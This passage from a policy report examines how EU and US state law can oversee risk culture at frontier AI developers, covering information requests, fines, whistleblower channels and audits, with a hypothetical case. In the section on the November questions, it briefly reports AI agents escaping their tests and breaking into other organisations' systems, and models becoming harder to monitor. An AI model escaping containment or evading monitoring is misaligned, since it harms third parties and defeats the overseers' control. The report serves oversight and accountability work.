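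| Model Report (Commitment 7) | By the time the model goes on the market, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days | How the company decided to proceed, and what resources its testers had |
| Serious incident report (Commitment 9) | Between two and 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm | What happened, with a root cause analysis to follow |
| Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | The Code sets no duty to send it | Whether the company followed its own framework, and why not |
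| Records of key decisions (Measure 10.1) | On request | Who decided what, and on what grounds |

The safety framework should contain at least something on culture, because Measure 1.1 requires it to describe the company's measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk under the chapter, including the governance mitigations in Commitment 8. But the description need only be "high-level", and the only governance item that Measure 1.1 lists separately is the allocation of responsibility. A company could therefore describe its committees in detail and cover culture with one sentence on its annual staff survey.

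The Model Report contains better evidence on resources. Signatories must describe the access and other resources that their internal testers received, and the Code specifies what these should be. For example, it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for a model evaluation for most systemic risks. If a report shows that the testers had six days, an official can ask why without knowing anything about the company's culture. Signatories must also describe how they decided to proceed with the model, but the company writes this account itself and the Code does not require it to record who disagreed.

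The framework assessment could be more revealing. A signatory must carry one out at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is failing or that its staff are not following it. The assessment must list any times the signatory did not follow its framework, explain why, and include a plan to prevent more. Companies rarely have to write down their own failures like this. But the duty to notify the AI Office covers only the framework and its updates. The AI Office will receive a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed if the company updates it after an assessment, but may receive nothing otherwise.

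The assessment also compares the company's conduct with its own framework. A developer that promised to survey its staff complies by holding the survey, even if the results are very poor. It would have to report a failure to act on the results as non-adherence only if it had promised to act on them.

Signatories may wait for a request before compiling the records under Measure 10.1. Until then, a company could reasonably keep its board minutes, test plans and emails in different places. The risk for officials is that the company chooses which emails count as evidence of a "key decision".

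*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a related criticism in its study of how well the Act deals with AI systems that act with little supervision. It argues that the Act leaves providers extensive discretion and that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to intervene effectively. The argument applies at least as well to culture, because a regulator with access to a model can test it without the developer's cooperation, but can learn about a launch meeting only from the people who were there or from what they wrote down.

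The AI Office may also get information from employees and from businesses that build products on a model. Employees can use its whistleblower tool, with the legal protection and gaps already described. Businesses can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act, as a law firm's article on Mondaq explains. A well-supported complaint can be the basis for an inquiry. These businesses might notice that a model is unsafe, but they would rarely know that an engineer had tried to warn someone.

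### Requests, evaluations and measures

The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office has started to use them. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The powers also apply to providers based outside the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Officials can begin an investigation on their own initiative, according to *Recital 162* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

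Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance with the Act. This is the most useful power for investigating culture because it is not limited to technical documents. Officials could ask for survey results by team, the rules for managers' bonuses, a log of internal reports and the minutes of a launch meeting. A company cannot refuse by calling these trade secrets, because the Act provides for the information to be kept confidential but does not exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

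A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, and the purpose must be compliance with the Act, not the Code. Officials who wanted the results of a staff survey would therefore need to explain how they relate to the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They probably could not make a company conduct a new survey, because that would require it to create evidence instead of supplying what it already has.

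Another problem is that, under Article 91, the company's authorised representatives supply the information, and its lawyers may do so on their behalf. If officials ask whether staff feel able to object to a launch, the reply will come from the management whose conduct is in question, after the lawyers have reviewed it. The company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading, so it has good reason to be accurate about facts, but it can still give a flattering opinion of its own culture.

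Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when it has not received enough information to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

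An evaluation can show that a company's tests missed a problem, but not whether a tester noticed it and kept quiet. The most relevant part of Article 92 for culture is the "structured dialogue" that the AI Office may start with a provider, before requesting access, about its internal testing, safeguards and other internal procedures. Officials could use this dialogue to ask who can delay a launch and when someone last did so. But the provider can choose whom to send, and it is more likely to send a head of compliance than a junior engineer whose concerns were overruled.

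**Measures.** *Article 93* allows the Commission to request three kinds of action from a provider:

- appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level; and
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Although the power is called a "request", the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. But the general power to request compliance measures covers Article 53, on documentation and copyright, and Article 54, on providers' representatives in the EU. It does not mention Article 55, on systemic risk. To request a change in how a company mitigates systemic risk, the Commission would first need an evaluation that had raised serious concern about the model. Very bad results from a staff survey would not be enough. Even after such an evaluation, a company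 could argue that "mitigation measures" means safeguards on the model and not a new policy on dissent. The power to restrict or withdraw a model does not expressly depend on an evaluation, but it would be hard to defend using it as "necessary and appropriate" because of bad survey results.

The Commission could achieve more through negotiation. If a provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue on measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The commitments must address a systemic risk at EU level, but the Commission and the provider could agree on the details. A provider might commit to an outside survey every six months, a written reply to each objection within ten days and a seat for the chief risk officer at every launch decision. These commitments would be much easier to enforce than "promote a healthy risk culture". However, the provider would have to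 volunteer them, and would probably do so only if it feared a worse outcome.

### Interviews and inspections

None of these powers allows officials to require an interview with an employee or to enter a provider's premises. *Recital 164* (Mishcon de Reya) describes the AI Office's means of investigation as requests for documents and information, evaluations, and requests for measures. *Section 5* (Mishcon de Reya), which lists the Act's provisions on supervising model providers, has no article on inspections.

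Article 53 requires providers to cooperate "as necessary" with the Commission when it exercises its powers under the Act. An official might cite this duty when asking to speak to a testing team, but it would be a weak basis for a new power to interview staff. Employees may still agree to talk. The Code's third draft would have committed signatories to interviews, but the final version does not.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission broader investigative powers. When the Commission investigates a very large platform or search engine, it may interview anyone who consents. It may also enter the company's premises, examine its records, ask for explanations of how the company is organised and question key personnel.

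The 2026 amendments gave the Commission similar powers over some AI products. According to the Mondaq article, the AI Office has exclusive competence over certain AI systems, including those built by the same company as the underlying model. For these systems, the new Article 75a allows the Office to inspect premises and conduct interviews.

| Power | Models under the AI Act | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Very large platforms under the DSA |
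|---|---|---|---|
| Request information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interview staff | No | Yes, during an inspection | Yes, with consent, and key personnel during an inspection |
| Enter premises | No | Yes | Yes |

If a developer's chatbot runs on its own model, officials could enter the building and question staff when investigating the chatbot, but would have to request information in writing when investigating the model. The same engineers may work on both, so an interview about the chatbot's safeguards might easily turn to the pressure on the team that tested the model. The questions would still have to concern the subject of the inspection, and it is unclear how far officials could use the answers in a case against the company as a model provider.

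The Digital Omnibus amendments did not close this gap for models. The Commission's edition of the Act, which marks the changes the Omnibus made up to 27 July 2026, shows none in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. The Commission must adopt procedural rules on how it conducts evaluations and what safeguards companies have before it fines them. These rules can settle how officials use an existing power, including who may attend a meeting and how long a company has to respond, but they cannot add a right to question staff, because lawmakers left that right out of the Act.

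### How large a fine could be

Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" did any of four things:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93; or
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

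The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |

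A company with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to 7.5% of it. Article 101 does not reduce the maximum fine for small firms, although the Act's general penalties do. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance company's guide, notes that small and medium-sized enterprises and start-ups pay no more than the lower of the two amounts under the general penalties, but it treats the fines for model providers as a separate power. The lower amount in this example would be €6 million, though most companies with a turnover of €200 million are too large to count as small or medium-sized. A smaller developer would have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

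The maximum fine matters less than what the Commission would have to prove. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, send the company its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A judge reviewing a fine for poor culture alone would want to know which provision of the Act the company had infringed, and Article 55 does not mention promoting a healthy risk culture.

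Article 101 also requires the Commission to take into account commitments a company made in a code of practice, but does not specify whether these should lower or raise the fine. A company might argue that signing showed good faith and that it deserves credit for the Measures it followed. The Commission could respond that the company had promised to do better and knew what good practice looked like. Both arguments are reasonable, and the outcome will probably depend on whether the company tried to keep the promise at issue.

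Companies have less incentive to answer quickly under the AI Act than under the DSA, which allows periodic penalties that grow until a company complies. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for calculating the amount, but does not expressly give the Commission power to impose one.

### A survey that nobody acts on

Northmere, the imaginary developer with 800 staff, has a turnover of €20 billion and has signed the Safety and Security chapter. In March it surveys its employees. Of the 45 people on the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, 32 say that opposing a launch would damage their careers. The executives read the results, tell nobody and change nothing. In June they release a new model.

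The AI Office is unlikely to find out at first. Northmere held the annual survey mentioned in its framework, so its next framework assessment records no failure. Its Model Report accurately describes the launch decision as unanimous.

Suppose that in July one of the testers sends the survey results to the AI Office. Officials now have good evidence that Northmere has broken Measure 8.3, because the survey found the opposite of what the Code gives as a sign of a healthy culture and the company did nothing in response. Northmere could point to its chief executive's speeches on safety and its clear whistleblower policy, but these would not explain why it ignored the answers of the people who know most about the model's dangers. Even so, the Commission cannot fine Northmere just for breaking a promise in the Code, and nobody has yet shown a breach of Article 55.

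The AI Office uses Article 91 to request the survey results for each team and any record of how managers responded. It cites Article 55 as the legal basis and explains that it wants to know whether the June risk assessment is reliable. Northmere must answer. If it sends only the company-wide figure, that 88% of staff feel comfortable raising concerns, it has supplied incomplete information. The Commission could fine it up to €600 million for that if the omission was intentional or negligent. It would not have to prove anything about Northmere's culture. This is the simplest route to a fine in this case, and Northmere can avoid it by sending everything the AI Office requested.

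Northmere sends the full results and admits that it took no action. Officials still cannot tell whether fear affected the June assessment, so they open an evaluation of the model under Article 92 and will base their next step on what they find about the model.

If the experts find that Northmere's tests were sound and its safeguards work, the Commission will have no serious concern about a systemic risk to justify requesting mitigation measures. The AI Office can tell Northmere that it has not complied with Measure 8.3 and monitor it more closely. It might also publicise the matter, which could harm a company trying to recruit researchers more than a small fine would. But 32 testers would still be afraid to object, and the Commission would have no clear power to make Northmere address their fear.

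If the experts find that the model gives serious help with cyberattacks, which Northmere's report had ruled out, officials request the testers' messages. They learn that two testers had thought the cyber tests too easy but decided not to say so before the launch. Northmere breached Article 55 because its evaluation fell short of the state of the art and because it failed to assess and mitigate a systemic risk. The company might call this an honest technical mistake, but the survey makes negligence much easier to prove. Northmere's executives had known for three months that most of the team would not speak up, and they relied on the team's silence anyway.

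The Commission could then use Article 93 to request safeguards against cyber misuse, or to restrict the model until Northmere added them. If Northmere offered in a structured dialogue to log every objection and have an outside firm repeat the survey, the Commission could make those promises binding. It could also fine Northmere up to €600 million for the breaches of Article 55.

The survey is the most damaging document in the case, but Northmere had no firm duty to run it, since surveys are only one of the Code's seven examples. A rival that had never asked its testers whether they were afraid would have had no such record to hand over, so officials would have found it harder to prove that its executives knew.

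## What has the EU AI Office done with its powers so far?

In the four months after its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Office is known to have sent companies two rounds of written questions. By early December, no fine, order or finding against a provider of a general-purpose model had become public. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as gathering information about incidents. The requests the Commission announced on 2 December went to app stores, a search engine and Meta under the Digital Services Act (*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

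### The August requests

Published accounts give different dates for the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Forkast (2026) gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

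The AI Office called each letter a "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He inferred that the AI Office expected providers to have already prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a Euractiv report, describes copyright questions sent to more than 30 companies and separate safety questions sent to selected developers. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. In November, however, she said it had written to all the main AI companies.

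The safety questions in Nemko Digital's summary covered:

- cybersecurity and physical protection, including against theft of a model by people or by other AI systems;
- the access that developers give to outside evaluators;
- what developers do about those evaluators' safety recommendations; and
- how developers monitor the use of a model after release.

None of these accounts mentions a question about governance or culture, but they are second-hand, and the extra questions on Article 55 may have covered more than Euractiv learned.

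### The November questions

The second round followed incidents that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public. At the end of July, an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to The Financial Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

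In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of the story, said the AI Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. The October reports were probably about the August letters, because Virkkunen described the same subjects and in November spoke of only two rounds.

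On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Three days later, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which of them happened in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies corrected their practices (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). According to Uuk's summary of a Commission spokesperson's account, the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to the incidents. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

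Virkkunen said all the companies had answered the August questions and the AI Office was analysing the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic had also filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but these did not give the Commission a full picture. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Any system of self-reporting is limited in this way, because a company can report only what its managers know. That depends partly on whether an engineer who notices something odd feels free to mention it.

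It is also uncertain whether the Act applies to these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and Euronews raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from testing. A company could argue that its duties begin when it places a model on the EU market. The Commission could answer that Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. The outcome matters because risk culture influences many decisions made before release. If the company's argument succeeded, officials could examine how a developer handles a model already on the market but would struggle to ask about the team whose test went wrong.

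### How near the questions came to Commitment 8

| Subject of the question | Round | Bearing on Commitment 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft | August | Little, unless the answer says who is responsible |
| Access for outside evaluators | August | Some, since Measure 8.1 includes external assurance |
| Response to evaluators' recommendations | August | Closer, since it shows what the company does with bad news |
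| Monitoring after release | August | Little, unless the answer covers staff and resources |
| Number and location of incidents, and models involved | November | Little |
| Changes to risk assessment, security and safety practices | November | Closest, since the changes could include new roles, staff or reporting routes |
| Models that are harder to monitor | November | Little |

A company could answer the question about changed practices without mentioning its organisation. It might write that it had cut its test environment off from the internet and added automatic alarms. Both measures would be useful, but the answer would not explain why nobody had taken them before.

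Officials could address Commitment 8 much more directly by asking who approved the test, whether anyone had warned that it was unsafe, how that person was answered, and whether the safety team had enough people to check the set-up. Article 91 would allow these questions, and an actual incident links them to systemic risk in a way that a bad staff survey does not.

The Commission had also published its study of Commitment 8, which officials could have used as a guide, nine days before it sent the November questions. Nothing in the accounts of those questions suggests that officials used it.

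### Dialogue and the Signatory Taskforce

Besides making formal requests, the AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues since August 2025. In these, officials and providers discuss how the provider assesses and mitigates systemic risks. The European Commission describes the dialogues as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a set of answers about its powers. It expected to intensify them after August 2026 and to use formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

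One advantage of a dialogue for risk culture is that officials can ask to meet a model provider's testers, even though they cannot compel interviews with its staff. The company can refuse, and the public may never learn of the request.

The AI Office also explains the Code to companies through the Signatory Taskforce, where it and signatories discuss how to apply individual Measures. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, it explained that evidence of how people use a model after release can inform the assessment of systemic risk under Measure 3.5. It also discussed clauses that let a developer accept more risk if a rival has already released a comparably risky model. It said companies could rely on such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

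The reported topics did not include Commitment 8, and it is unclear whether the three earlier meetings covered it. The discussion of rivals' models was still relevant to risk culture, because pressure to keep up with a competitor is a common reason to ignore an awkward test result. A chief executive can no longer justify relaxing a safeguard just by pointing to a competitor's launch. At a later meeting, the AI Office could explain in similar detail what evidence it expects under Measure 8.3, such as survey results by team, without amending the Code.

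### The whistleblower tool

The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets it hear from people other than the managers and lawyers who answer its formal requests. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report in any official EU language through a secure inbox, where they can also track their report and answer questions anonymously. The AI Office has also promised documented internal procedures to protect their identities.

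Its two other channels are not anonymous. One is a general complaints tool, which does not accept complaints about model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. The other is for businesses that build products on a provider's model.

Anonymity is especially valuable to a researcher in California, who can't rely on the EU's rules against retaliation. It works less well in a small team, because an employer may be able to guess who reported a test result that only four people saw. Officials also have to check what they are told, and a formal request for the minutes of one particular meeting could alert the company that somebody had talked. They could reduce this risk by asking for the minutes of every launch meeting that year.

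Help Net Security mentions no deadline for a reply and no rule on trade secrets, both of which the Code's chairs had recommended.

### Staff

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs had supported a safety unit of 100 people.

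The AI Office was also recruiting about 40 contract staff, with applications due by 8 September, according to Forkast. Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80 people. Most of the unit's existing staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The new posts listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. These roles suit the work of examining models and preparing cases, but none is for a specialist in how organisations behave. This may help explain why the questions so far have been mainly about technical safeguards.

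Verdict reports that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the Lead Scientific Adviser. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, led the Cambridge review that scored companies' safety policies in 2023. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by October, critics within the EU were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

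### The dispute over what comes next

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued in May that the office's first months of enforcement would influence whether providers treated the Code as a serious compliance framework or "a voluntary gesture". The article described the office's powers as a sequence that begins with requests for information. Virkkunen said in November that such requests always come first and that investigations could follow.

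Three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders that month. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to be ready to move from information requests to evaluations, fines and removing a model from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, for example about their use of computing power.

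Verification would probably help more with Commitment 8 than escalation would, because an evaluation covers only the model. An official who could check how a company uses its chips could tell whether the safety team received the computing power promised under Measure 8.2.

In October, Hungary's government proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would work inside AI developers, where they could take part in development and testing and could slow or stop risky models (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* (caleaeuropeana.ro) reports that the evaluators would be independent and would have security clearance before an incident occurred. Finland and Estonia made a more modest request, for an EU response to serious incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

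An expert who attends launch meetings would see things that minutes leave out, such as a tester who starts to object and then stops. But staff might behave differently in front of an official, and an expert who spends a year with a team may come to share its assumptions. The larger obstacle is that the Act does not let officials enter a model provider's premises, so the EU would need new legislation or the companies' consent.

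Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that regulators need more than access, because developers make value judgements that look like technical ones. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious and defensible, but OpenAI had no duty to present it as a choice. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where developers make such judgements. Each company would disclose its decisions and the principles behind them, but the AI Office would not prescribe the answers.

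This would make part of Measure 8.3 easier to check. To assess whether a company takes a "reasoned and balanced approach", officials could compare its reasons with those of its rivals. They still would not learn whether anyone inside the company had argued for a different decision, unless the list also included dissenting views.

There is a reasonable case for the Commission's cooperative start. OpenAI and Anthropic told officials about the incidents before going public, and companies may become less open if every disclosure leads to a penalty. Standards for the field are also still developing, so officials can learn from providers while explaining what they expect. But after a year of dialogue, the Commission still learned of some incidents through the press.

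The Commission could be lenient about problems that companies report voluntarily and strict when they withhold information it requests. It can already fine them for withholding it.

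## What do US laws and agreements require inside a developer?

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York finalized the wording of its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois passed a similar law that summer. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, describes a state-led approach in the absence of federal legislation.

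The laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, to be truthful about it and to follow what they publish. The word "culture" does not appear in California's SB 53, the operative sections of New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois provisions on developers.

### What a developer must publish in California

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Most of its governance duties apply to *large frontier developers*, the companies in this group that also had annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 addresses *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

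AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". Lawmakers did not specify which practices, so a developer could describe a board risk committee, a chief risk officer with a veto or a monthly meeting of its research heads.

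California's law requires a company to "comply with" its own framework. If the framework requires the risk committee to review every launch, the company breaks the law by launching a model without that review. The state's attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million per violation, without having to prove that the launch was dangerous.

This rule also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a framework in which "senior leaders consider the results" is very hard to breach. A developer can later weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

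The Act also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about their compliance with the framework. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The ban could apply to claims about culture. Suppose Northmere, the imaginary developer, stated on its website that its testers feel free to object, although its own survey had found that most did not. That would be a claim about how Northmere manages risk, and its executives could hardly call it reasonable, so California could seek a penalty. A careful lawyer would probably advise Northmere to avoid the problem by publishing nothing about how its testers feel.

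The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, although several violations would cost more. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

Only the attorney general can bring these cases. SB 53 does not let the state inspect a developer or order an audit. Once a case is in court, however, the ordinary rules of civil litigation let the attorney general demand documents and question employees under oath. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, cannot compel interviews when it investigates a model.

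### The anonymous channel and protection for staff

Under SB 53, large developers must give certain employees a way to report a serious danger or a breach of the Act internally and anonymously. The developer must update whoever made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in a report.

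These rules make it harder for managers to keep an engineer's warning from the board. The directors don't have to act on the reports, but they could not easily claim later that they weren't told. The duties are also more precise than the EU Code's indicator on reporting channels, so a missing monthly update is clearly a breach.

A developer may not use a contract to stop a *covered employee* from reporting such a danger or breach to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, or retaliate against an employee who does. The Act therefore protects people who raise a concern only inside the company. The Code's indicator on retaliation does not cover them. Unlike the EU's whistleblower directive, the Act also protects an engineer who has good reason to believe that a model poses a specific and substantial danger but can't identify a broken rule. The Act does not protect employees who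 report to a newspaper.

The Act's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would cover a tester but not a salesperson who overheard that the company had skipped a test. Other employees can still report violations of the Act under California's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protection before passing the bill.

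The rules on staff are in the state's Labor Code, and the $1 million penalty does not apply to them. Employees enforce these rules by suing, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the Act lets no other private party sue. An employee must first show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if she had not made the report.

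A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees" in deciding whether to grant it. This is the closest SB 53 comes to addressing risk culture, because the judge has to consider how one person's dismissal might discourage colleagues from speaking up.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley notes that the amended version of 27 March 2026 closely follows California's law.

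| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published governance practices | How the developer "approaches" them | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Ban on misleading statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous channel and quarterly reports to directors | Yes | No | Yes |
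| Ban on retaliation | Yes, and employees can sue | No | Yes, but the Act provides no penalty or right to sue |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The main text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter on disclosure than California's law. It requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", so a single vague sentence on governance would be easier to challenge. The maximum penalties were originally $10 million and $30 million, but lawmakers reduced them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

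New York's law also creates an office with power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office may consider further reporting requirements that help safety and transparency, so it could ask developers to report the committees and reporting lines behind their frameworks. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has experience judging how companies manage risk because it supervises banks and insurers.

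Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring audits. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets conditions for these audits. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier model safety. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

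The auditor must write a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. This assessment could cover part of the developer's risk culture. To judge a chief risk officer's power, for example, an auditor would want to know how often she had asked for a delay, what happened next and who decides her pay.

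The auditor's access may be too narrow to fully assess a developer's safety culture. The Act grants access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but does not mention interviews, so a company could hand over its meeting minutes but refuse to let the auditor talk to its testers. The whistleblower rules are also outside the section the auditor must check, so the auditor does not have to find out whether staff trust the anonymous reporting channel.

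Developers must publish a summary of the audit's findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. They face a penalty for not having an audit, but not for a bad result. A bad result could still be expensive, because the auditor must describe material deviations from the rules, and the attorney general could use that description to show that the company had broken its own framework.

The sponsor of Illinois's SB 315 lists whistleblower protection among its main features (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). SB 315 bans retaliation in almost the same words as California's law but does not list it among the breaches that carry a penalty. An employee who faced retaliation would have to rely on other law, such as the state's older Whistleblower Act.

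### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills that made California the first state to regulate who may audit AI, though it does not require developers to have an audit. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 1 January 2029. SB 813 lets them apply for a voluntary government credential as an Independent Verification Organization.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes strict independence rules. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months.

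The laws cover audits of internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Because SB 53 is state law, an auditor could check whether directors received the quarterly reports and whether the company followed its published governance practices. The audit would not cover bonuses, leadership or staff's willingness to object unless the developer had made promises about them in its framework. A developer could ask for a broader review, but a developer with a poor culture has little reason to.

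An audit can reduce a company's legal liability, which may persuade some developers to pay for one. On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq reports that the order contemplates placing verification organisations inside frontier companies, where they could observe much more than an auditor who reads documents.

### What the EU names and the states penalise

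The EU Code lists seven signs of a healthy risk culture. California makes three of them legal requirements: a reporting channel, notice of employees' rights and protection from retaliation. The same three have counterparts in EU whistleblower law. None of the three state laws covers the other four, which are the tone leaders set, challenge to decisions, staff incentives and staff surveys. The states also penalise misleading statements about risk management, which are not on the Code's list.

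The states' approach is easier to enforce, because dismissals, missing reports and false statements are specific events that a court can examine. It does less to address the conditions that make people keep quiet. An AI Office official can ask a signatory why its testers are afraid to object, but California's attorney general has no clear basis for asking a company the same question unless it has made a claim or promise about it. Enforcement in California also depends partly on employees coming forward, and those too afraid to use an anonymous channel are unlikely to sue.

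If a developer uses one framework for both the EU Code and SB 53, and promises in it to survey staff every year, California could penalise the developer for skipping the survey, even though the Code makes it optional.

### The White House accord

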